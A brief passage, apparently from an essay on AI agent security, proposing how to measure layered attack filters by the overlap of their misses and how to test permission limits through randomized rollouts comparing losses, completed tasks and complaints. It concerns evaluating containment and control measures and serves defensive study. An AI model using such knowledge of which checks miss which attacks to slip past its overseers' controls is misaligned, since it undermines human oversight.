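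Developers who combine several checks need to know which attacks each one missed. If three filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks, the share that gets past all three could be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent, depending on how much their misses overlap. Companies that introduce new limits gradually could also assign them to some teams at random and compare losses, completed tasks and complaints between the groups. Finding that tight permissions cut losses sharply and prevented few tasks from being completed would add measured evidence to the arguments for containment. If better filters cut losses as much with less trouble, developers should work on those next.
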